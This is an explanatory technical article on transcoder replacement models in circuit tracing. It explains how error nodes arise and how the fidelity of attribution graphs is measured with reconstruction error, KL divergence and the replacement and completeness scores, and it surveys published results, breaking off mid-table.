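# Error nodes and the fidelity of transcoder replacement models in circuit tracing

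## What is a transcoder replacement model, and where do error nodes come from?

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a neural network's internal computation in understandable terms. A researcher picks a prompt, replaces the model components that are hardest to interpret with approximations built from more interpretable parts, and draws a graph of how those parts influenced one another and the output. Most later work builds on the version from the AI company Anthropic, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied to a small research model and to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

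The approximation always misses something, and the graph represents what it misses as error nodes. These nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains them. How far to trust the graph depends on how much of the computation passes through error nodes and whether a different approximation of the same model would have produced the same graph.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, which begins as the token's embedding, looked up in a table, and which every layer then updates twice. First an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer transforms the vector at each token separately. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable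 LLM Feature Circuits*, layer $l$ computes at token $t$:

$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h attn^{(l,h)}\left(x_{pre}^{(l,t)};\, x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + MLP^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Here $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. Each sublayer only adds to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and say that sublayers "read from" it and "write to" it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Most models also normalise the stream before a sublayer reads it, which includes dividing by a measure of the stream's size.

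An attention head has two parts. The query–key (QK) part computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much the head reads from each earlier token. The output–value (OV) part applies a fixed linear map to the vectors the head reads. If the attention pattern is held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of those vectors.

The MLP is harder to explain. It computes many weighted sums of its input, passes each through a nonlinear function, and adds up the results to make its output. Each weighted sum, together with its nonlinear function, is a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model that has more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many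 concepts.

### Why transcoders and not sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy for superposition is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild one of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as surnames or a programming language. But an SAE describes the model's state at only one place and does not explain how an MLP changes that state.

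To link an SAE feature before an MLP with one after it, a researcher therefore has to go through the MLP itself. Write $z$ for the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ for that of the later one and $y$ for the MLP's output. A standard estimate of the influence is the activation times the gradient:

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

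The last factor is the slope of the MLP. Because the MLP is nonlinear, that slope changes from input to input, so the estimate applies only to the input it was computed on. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on a single sentence may show that this feature activates some later feature, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later feature stays inactive in other sentences where the Polish feature is active.

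A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP instead of describing its surroundings. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a single hidden layer that is much wider than the MLP's and mostly inactive:

$$z(x) = ReLU(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit is a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is feature $i$'s encoder direction, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. All the features together make up the dictionary. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

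$$\|MLP(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

where the first term rewards accurate prediction and the second pushes most activations to zero.

The nonlinearity has moved into the features, where each has its own threshold. Between the output of one feature and the threshold of the next there is now only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, at the same token and along the residual stream, is

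$$z^{(l,i)} \left(f_{dec}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{enc}^{(l',i')}\right)$$

The activation varies with the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights and so is the same for every prompt. The dot product of a feature's encoder direction with each token's embedding also shows which tokens most directly excite the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens included *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*. They could therefore guess, without running a sentence through the model, that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

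Transcoder features also seem about as interpretable as SAE features. The same researchers inspected 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which features came from which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. Because the samples were small and the researchers were evaluating a method they had invented, the result supports little more than the claim that transcoder features are no less interpretable than SAE features.

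However, a transcoder can produce the right output by a route that the MLP does not take, because it learns to approximate the MLP's function from examples of inputs and outputs. An SAE does not have this problem, since it describes a state and can only misdescribe it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

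### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoder just described is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), since its features write only to the output of the MLP layer at which they read. Ameisen and colleagues mainly used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the true MLP output there. The feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

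$$a^\ell = JumpReLU\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero up to a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The sum means that every layer up to and including $\ell$ has a hand in reconstructing the output of layer $\ell$, each through its own decoder matrix. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

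$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$$

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{dec,i}^\ell\| \cdot a_i^\ell\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researcher chooses. $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, so its norm grows with the size of each one. The function tanh is nearly linear close to zero and levels off at 1, so one active feature adds at most $\lambda$ to the penalty on a token, however many layers it writes to.

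A set of PLTs is the special case in which every decoder matrix from an earlier layer is zero. The sum then has one term, $\hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell} a^\ell$, and each feature has a single decoder vector. This is the transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues, trained once for each layer, except for differences in the bias terms, the activation function and the form of the penalty.

For the same number of features, a CLT has as many encoder parameters as a set of PLTs and roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features on 18L, their 18-layer research transformer, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

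### Building the local replacement model

The simplest way to use a trained set of transcoders is to run the original model with every MLP output $y^\ell$ replaced by its reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$. This is the replacement model. Attention works as usual. Errors accumulate because the first reconstruction is slightly off, so the next transcoder receives an input unlike its training inputs, and its own output drifts further.

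For the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the same procedure with PLTs on the open Qwen-3 models.

1. Run the original model on the prompt. At each layer and token, record the MLP's input and output, the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation.
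2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder reconstruction $\hat{y}$.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values, so that they no longer respond to anything earlier in the model.
4. At each layer and token, compute the error vector $e = y - \hat{y}$ and add it to the reconstruction as a constant.

Freezing removes every nonlinearity except the features' own thresholds. Adding the error makes every residual stream activation and every output of the local replacement model equal to that of the original. The first MLP layer contributes $\hat{y} + e = y$, so the next layer receives the same input as in the original model. Its features therefore activate as they did when the researcher computed its error, which makes its contribution exact too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the logits.

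This agreement is not evidence that the transcoder is good. If the transcoder's decoder matrices contained only zeros, then $\hat{y} = 0$ and $e = y$ everywhere, and the local replacement model would still reproduce the original's output exactly, because the error vectors would contain the original's recorded values of $y$. A good transcoder gives the same exact match, but the error vectors supply less of it.

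The agreement also doesn't extend beyond the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the local replacement model behaves identically "only on the given input", since the error terms belong to that input. If a researcher changes an activation partway through, the original MLPs downstream compute new outputs, while the error vectors in the local replacement model keep their old values. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and departs from it further away. Researchers can find out whether the two models share a mechanism only by testing how they respond to such changes. Ameisen and colleagues call the similarity of these responses mechanistic faithfulness.

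### From the model to the graph

The attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four kinds of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token | Yes | Yes |
| Error node | The vector $e$ at one layer and token | No | Yes |
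| Output logit | One candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ carries the direct effect of $s$ on the target's pre-activation, which is the target's value before its threshold applies. Ameisen and colleagues define it as the activation of the source times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^T J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

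The sum covers every layer to which $s$ writes before the layer $\ell_t$ where $t$ reads. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian of the frozen model, the linear map that carries a vector from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, with MLPs, attention patterns and denominators held fixed. Its token positions are omitted here. It expands into a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays at its token along the residual stream or moves to another token through an attention head, in which case its contribution is multiplied by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV map. For an error node, the vector $e$ replaces the activation times the decoder vector, and for an embedding node, the embedding does. For a logit node, the unembedding direction replaces the encoder vector.

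Hanna and Ameisen compute all the edges into a target with one backward pass, without enumerating paths. They inject the target's encoder direction as a gradient where the target reads its input, run the backward pass, and take the dot product of the gradient at each earlier node with that node's output vector. For a whole prompt, the process took seconds on the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two on the 14-billion-parameter one.

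The edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

This follows from the way the residual stream works. The stream at layer $\ell_t$ is a sum of embeddings, reconstructions and error vectors, each carried forward by fixed linear maps. The encoder takes a dot product with that sum, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. (Bias terms, where a transcoder has them, contribute a further constant.)

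This made-up example, which uses two-dimensional vectors and omits normalisation and attention, shows where the errors come from. The embedding is (0.5, 0) and the first MLP outputs (3, 1). The transcoder has one active feature, with activation 2 and decoder direction (1.2, 0), so it reconstructs (2.4, 0) and leaves an error of (0.6, 1). A feature in the next layer has encoder direction (1, 1). Its incoming edges are 0.5 from the embedding, 2.4 from the earlier feature and 1.6 from the error node, which add up to 4.5. The original stream, (3.5, 1), gives the same 4.5. If the transcoder instead reconstructed (0, 0), the edges would be 0.5 from the embedding and 4 from the error node. The total would still be 4.5, but the error node's share of it would rise from 36% to 89%.

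An error node has no incoming edges because there is no linear rule for what produced the error. The error does depend on the MLP's input, since it is the difference between two nonlinear functions of that input. But tracing that dependence would require differentiating through the original MLP, which the transcoder was meant to avoid. The method therefore treats the error as a constant, and error nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "pop out of nowhere". A researcher who works backwards from an output has to stop at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph two summary scores, the replacement score and the completeness score, which measure how much of the influence comes from error nodes.

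There are far fewer error nodes than feature nodes, but each one is much coarser. Each MLP layer has one error node per token, so a ten-token prompt in 18L, which has 17 MLP layers, has 170 error nodes. By comparison, there are roughly a hundred active features at every token position. An error node combines everything the transcoder missed at that layer and token, whether one missing concept or many small inaccuracies, while a feature node represents a single learned unit with known encoder and decoder directions.

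A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, which is too many to inspect, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph tracks the information that attention heads move between tokens through the OV maps. It doesn't show why the heads attended where they did, because the attention patterns are constants taken from the original run. Sometimes the missing part is what needs explaining. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph runs from the earlier "Sally" token to the output, but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it also came after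 "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

Error nodes hold only missing MLP output, so they do not record this gap. Frozen attention patterns are part of the edge weights and are treated as given, so the gap would remain even if the transcoders made no errors. Some newer tools try to close it. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now offers graphs from the OpenMOSS group that also trace the QK computation.

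### How error nodes entered circuit analysis

Error nodes predate transcoder graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M and wrote each activation as a reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance, and the researchers included them in their circuits alongside the features. In circuits for subject–verb agreement, removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. The researchers also noticed that a smaller share of the total effect passed through error nodes when the SAEs were qualitatively better, and suggested that this share could measure SAE quality.

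Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoder circuits, which had no error nodes, a few months later, in June 2024. Ameisen and colleagues combined the two approaches in March 2025 and added the cross-layer architecture.

Anthropic kept its own transcoders and training code private, so outside researchers needed open tools to run their own checks. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that builds the graphs and runs interventions on open models. Its project page lists ready-made PLTs for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families and a CLT for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. It lists both kinds for two small models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. The CLTs for Gemma-2 2B come in two sizes, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Anyone can therefore graph the same prompt with different dictionaries. Training a new CLT has also become feasible outside the large companies.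 In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on Llama-3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

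## How is the fidelity of a replacement model measured?

Researchers measure the fidelity of a replacement model in several ways. They check how closely each transcoder reproduces the output of its MLP layer, and whether the model still predicts the same tokens once transcoders have replaced all of its MLPs. For a single attribution graph, they measure how much of the influence on the output runs through features and how much comes from error nodes. A set of transcoders can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

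### Reconstruction error at each layer

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the transcoder's output with the MLP's, one layer at a time. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$FVU^\ell = \frac{E\left[\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}{E\left[\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{y}^\ell$ is the layer's average output and the expectations run over tokens of held-out text. A perfect transcoder has an FVU of 0. One that ignored its input and always returned the average output would have an FVU of 1, so a value above 1 means that the reconstruction is worse than a constant guess.

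A single FVU figure for a model is usually an average over layers, which can hide large differences between them. For one CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, FVU was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

An FVU also means little without its L0, since a transcoder can usually lower its error by activating more features. The same trained dictionary can even have two FVUs, depending on how it selects features. One method that Zhuo and colleagues tested selects the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens during training. Graphing a single prompt provides no such batch, so the method switches to fixed thresholds after training. With the fixed thresholds, which are the relevant setting for circuit tracing, FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04% and L0 over all layers fell from 360 to 289.

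FVU also depends on which tokens are included. In many models, the first token of a text has a very large activation, and because FVU squares the errors, a few such tokens could dominate the result. Zhuo and colleagues exclude any token whose activation norm exceeds 20 times the batch average at any layer, and almost all of these are first tokens. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) excludes the first two positions of every text.

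A more basic limitation of FVU is that it treats all directions in the output alike. Suppose that 99% of the variance in an MLP's output lies along a direction that no later layer uses, and 1% along a direction that determines the next token. A transcoder that missed only the second direction would have an FVU of 1% but fail to reproduce the model's next-token prediction, while one that missed only half the variance in the first would have an FVU of about 50% and leave the prediction unchanged.

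### Predictions of the whole replacement model

To measure how the replacement affects behaviour, researchers run the replacement model without error correction and compare its predictions with the original model's. The local replacement model can't be used for this test because its error correction makes its output always match the original's.

Ameisen and colleagues report top-1 agreement, the fraction of prompts on which the replacement model and the original have the same most likely next token. They used prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. This excludes the easiest tokens and probably makes the test harder than one on ordinary text. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model agreed with the original on about half of these prompts. They describe this as a "hard" evaluation, since one bad reconstruction anywhere in the model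 can change the top prediction.

Top-1 agreement ignores everything except which token comes first. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full distributions:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $i$, and $q_i$ is the replacement model's. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as the replacement model gives low probabilities to tokens that are likely under the original.

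Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results, even with a vocabulary of two tokens. If the original model assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the replacement assigns 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree on the top token, but the KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is only 0.0008. If the original assigns 0.9 and 0.1 and the replacement assigns 0.55 and 0.45, they agree on the top token, but the divergence is 0.29.

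Neither measure shows where in the model a difference arose, or how far to trust the graph of a particular prompt.

### Replacement and completeness scores

The two graph scores are specific to a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduced them, and Zhuo and colleagues give the full definitions. Both scores are computed from the edges of the unpruned attribution graph, where $A_{v,u}$ denotes the edge from node $u$ to node $v$.

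First, take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for the node it enters, so that each node's inputs sum to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the normalised edges along it. The matrix $\hat{A}^2$ contains the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $\hat{A}^3$ that of all three-edge paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is the sum over paths of every length:

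$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Edges only run forwards through the model, so no path returns to a node and the series ends after finitely many terms. The closed form follows because multiplying $I - \hat{A}$ by $I + \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \cdots$ cancels everything except $I$.

$B_{t,v}$ is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit $t$ passes through node $v$. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its normalised weight. It stops when it reaches a node with no inputs, which must be a token embedding or an error node.

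The replacement score is the probability of stopping at a token embedding:

$$Replacement = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

where $E$ is the set of embedding nodes. The rest of the probability, up to 1, goes to error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s normalised input that comes from embeddings and features. The score is the average of $f_v$, weighted by influence on the logit:

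$$Completeness = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

In their published convention, Zhuo and colleagues sum over every node that has inputs, namely the features and the logit, and give the logit a weight of 1.

Take a small graph with one token, two features and one logit, whose edges are already positive and normalised:

- Feature 1 gets 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from an error node.
- Feature 2 gets 0.5 from feature 1, 0.2 from the token and 0.3 from an error node.
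- The logit gets 0.6 from feature 2, 0.3 from feature 1 and 0.1 from an error node.

Feature 2 influences the logit only directly, so its influence is 0.6. Feature 1 has a direct edge of 0.3 and a path through feature 2 worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so its influence is also 0.6. The token contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 through its edge to feature 1 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through its edge to feature 2, so the replacement score is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. As a check, the error nodes contribute 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.40, and the two contributions sum to 1.

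| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of input from non-error nodes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Feature 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 1.80 |

The completeness score is 1.80 / 2.2 = 0.82.

The completeness score depends on which nodes the average includes. Averaging over the two features alone would give 0.90 / 1.2 = 0.75. Also including the token and error nodes, and counting them as fully explained because they have no error inputs, would give 2.8 / 3.2 = 0.88. Completeness scores from two programs are comparable only if both average over the same nodes.

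Programs also differ in which logits they start from. Ameisen and colleagues average over several logits, weighted by probability. By default, the circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues uses the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already covers 95% of the probability. Zhuo and colleagues use only the top token.

Completeness is always at least as high as replacement, and the gap depends on the length of the paths. A backward trace that ends at an error node enters it on exactly one step. The average error share per step is therefore the total error share divided by the average number of steps, $S$:

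$$Completeness = 1 - \frac{1 - Replacement}{S}$$

In the example, $S$ is 2.2, the total weight in the table, and 1 − 0.40 / 2.2 again gives 0.82. In a single chain of five steps where every node gets 10% of its input from an error node, the completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is only $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Completeness is useful for judging whether a typical node's inputs are visible, but the replacement score is a better guide to the chance of following an explanation all the way back to the prompt.

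### Pruning lowers the scores

Researchers usually read a pruned version of the graph that these formulas describe. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps just enough of the top-ranked ones to account for a chosen share of the total influence, 80% by default. It then ranks the remaining edges by their normalised weight times the influence of the node they enter, and keeps enough of the top-ranked ones to account for 98% of the total. The library of Hanna and colleagues uses the same defaults. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary.

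When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error, since a reader can no longer see what those nodes contributed. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Share of node influence kept | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

At the default setting, the graph is small enough to read, but 30% of the weighted input to its nodes comes from error nodes or pruned features. The score alone doesn't show how much of that is due to the transcoder and how much to the pruning, so comparing two transcoders requires the scores of their unpruned graphs.

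Removing a single node can change the scores a lot. Suppose a researcher removes feature 1 from the example above and counts its edges as error. The logit then gets 0.6 of its input from non-error nodes, and feature 2 gets only 0.2. The replacement score falls from 0.60 to 0.12 and completeness from 0.82 to 0.45. If the researcher instead deleted feature 1 and rescaled the remaining inputs to sum to 1, the replacement score would be 0.34. Researchers who publish a score for a pruned graph therefore have to say how they treated the pruned nodes.

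The diagrams in papers are usually even smaller, because researchers select the most interesting parts of a pruned graph and merge similar features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, which often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. A score reported next to such a diagram applies to the larger graph from which it was drawn.

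### What a high score leaves open

Because the scores use absolute values, they can understate an error node's effect when other inputs cancel. Suppose a feature gets +5 from one earlier feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node. The two features cancel, so the net input of 1 comes entirely from the error node, yet the error node's normalised share is only 1/11, or 9%. Conversely, two large errors can cancel each other and still count as a large error share. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would raise the error node's share in this example to 1/6 but remove all inhibition from the calculation.

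Frozen attention patterns count as fully explained in these scores. A copying prompt such as the "Aunt Sally" text could therefore score close to 1 even though its graph omits the important step. Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts whose target token had already appeared, so their averages include few such cases. Scores from graphs with separate attention nodes, such as those in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* (2026), would not be comparable with scores from graphs of models in which only the MLPs are replaced.

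**Sparsity.** A replacement model can score perfectly without explaining anything, so high fidelity is an achievement only when few units are active and a person can tell what they do. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph built from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, since nothing is missing from it. Its FVU and KL divergence would be zero for the same reason.

**Mechanism.** Even a graph with no error nodes would not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which researchers can only check with perturbation tests.

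### When the measures disagree

If all the measures tracked one underlying quality, researchers could use whichever was cheapest. Several experiments show that they don't.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small. Finetuning the transcoders end to end, which trains them on the behaviour of the whole replacement model, lowered KL divergence but did not improve the replacement score. One possible reason is that KL divergence is measured on the replacement model, while the replacement score is measured on the local replacement model. In the replacement model, a transcoder at layer 10 can learn to compensate for a mistake at layer 5. In the local replacement model, the error vector has already corrected that mistake, so the compensation introduces a new error.

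The same researchers added a skip connection to PLTs, a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. This lowered reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but again the replacement scores did not improve. They suspect that skip connections carry errors forward from earlier layers. But skip connections did seem to help on a small Llama model.

Of the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the one with the JumpReLU activation function had the worst FVU, 32.17%, but the second-best replacement score, 0.589. A CLT limited to the same number of features in every layer had an FVU of 27.64% and a replacement score of 0.577. The JumpReLU CLT had 452 active features per token over all layers, against 360 for the other, and the researchers attribute its score to the additional paths that these features provide. The difference between the two scores is small and comes from 100 prompts, so it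 is safer to conclude only that the second CLT's clearly better FVU did not lead to better graphs.

| Change | FVU or reconstruction error | KL divergence | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end finetuning (Lindsey and colleagues) | Not reported | Better | No better |
| Skip connections in PLTs on GPT-2 (Lindsey and colleagues) | Better | Not reported | No better |
| JumpReLU instead of a fixed number of features per layer (Zhuo and colleagues) | Worse | Not reported | Slightly better |
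| Pruned neurons with a linear map instead of transcoders (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Worse | Better | Not reported |

The most striking result is in the last row, where transcoders do worse than the neurons they were supposed to improve on. Shabalin and Piotrowski worked mainly with Google's open model Gemma 3 4B. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer, typically 32 to 128, and set the others to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features. The pruned MLP then works like a narrow transcoder that needed no training.

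On its own, this replacement was poor, with an FVU above 1. The researchers then added a linear map after each pruned MLP, $\hat{y} = Wy + b$, where $y$ is the pruned output. They trained these maps on a combination of FVU and KL divergence. The resulting model had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a substantially higher FVU. The same pattern appeared in other models. Adding more trainable terms, such as a skip connection, narrowed the FVU gap but did not lower KL further.

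Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct "is not relevant to model behavior". This could well be true, since FVU counts every direction in an MLP's output, whether or not later layers use it. The result from the additional terms is good evidence that better reconstruction need not improve predictions, since it did not do so among the neuron-based versions, which all had the same two training goals.

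The comparison with transcoders is weaker evidence because the linear maps were trained to lower KL divergence, and the paper reports no equivalent finetuning for the transcoders. On Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, the maps have about 220 million trained weights in total. Lindsey and colleagues found that end-to-end finetuning lowers the KL divergence of transcoders too, so some or all of the neurons' advantage may come from training the maps. The paper is also inconsistent about how pruned neurons perform without the maps. Its main text says that their KL divergence is high, but its appendix says that transcoders have a higher KL divergence than any version of the neurons.

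Average KL divergence could also miss structure that matters only occasionally. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they checked the text that most strongly activated the best candidate unit. The best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase for 75.6% of the phrases tested, and the best neuron for almost none. They are unsure whether the original model really represents such phrases as separate units. If it does, losing one of these units would change predictions only where its phrase occurs, which would barely affect the average KL divergence over ordinary web text.

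The experiment shows that a replacement model can have a low KL divergence without a low FVU. To show that transcoders reconstruct irrelevant structure, researchers would need to give the transcoders the same linear maps and training, or remove whatever the neurons fail to capture from the transcoders' output and check whether the predictions change.

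## How much of the computation do current transcoders leave unexplained?

Published cross-layer transcoders fail to reconstruct about a tenth to a third of the variance in MLP outputs. In the attribution graphs that researchers have scored, error nodes supply roughly 20% to 60% of the influence on the output. The ranges are wide because the figures come from different models, dictionaries and prompts, and a few are not comparable.

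### Reconstruction error

Ameisen and colleagues report the error of their largest CLTs for 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues trained smaller CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, and the best of these appears below. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | Total features | L0 over all layers | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
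| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 million | Unclear | about 20–30% |

Ameisen and colleagues call their measure normalised reconstruction error, which is probably FVU or something close to it. Draye and colleagues report that L0 fell below 100 a third of the way through training, but they don't say whether that figure is for one layer or all 16.

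More capable models seem to be harder to reconstruct. The Haiku CLT has three times as many features as the 18L CLT and activates more than twice as many on each token, yet its error is nearly twice as large. Ameisen and colleagues think part of the error arises because their dictionaries lack features for some concepts the model represents. The comparison is imperfect because they trained the 18L CLT only on pretraining text and the Haiku CLT on a mixture that included finetuning data.

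They also found that PLTs did worse than CLTs on every measure they tried, including reconstruction error. Both did much better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero.

### Why top-token agreement ranges from 50% to 98.7%

The 18L CLT with an error of 11.5% matched the original model's top token on only half of the test prompts, so the error is not the share of predictions that the replacement model gets wrong. Because 18L itself had completed all of those prompts correctly, replacing its MLPs cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. 18L was also less than 80% confident on each prompt, and a small disturbance can more easily change the top token when the original model has a plausible second choice.

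Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report much higher agreement. They studied how Qwen-3 models write facts from a conversation to an AI agent's memory, manage that memory when facts conflict, and read from it to answer questions. They used Hanna and Ameisen's released PLTs, which have 163,840 features per layer, and tested each model on 150 prompts, 50 for each stage.

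| Qwen-3 model | Top-token agreement | Average KL divergence |
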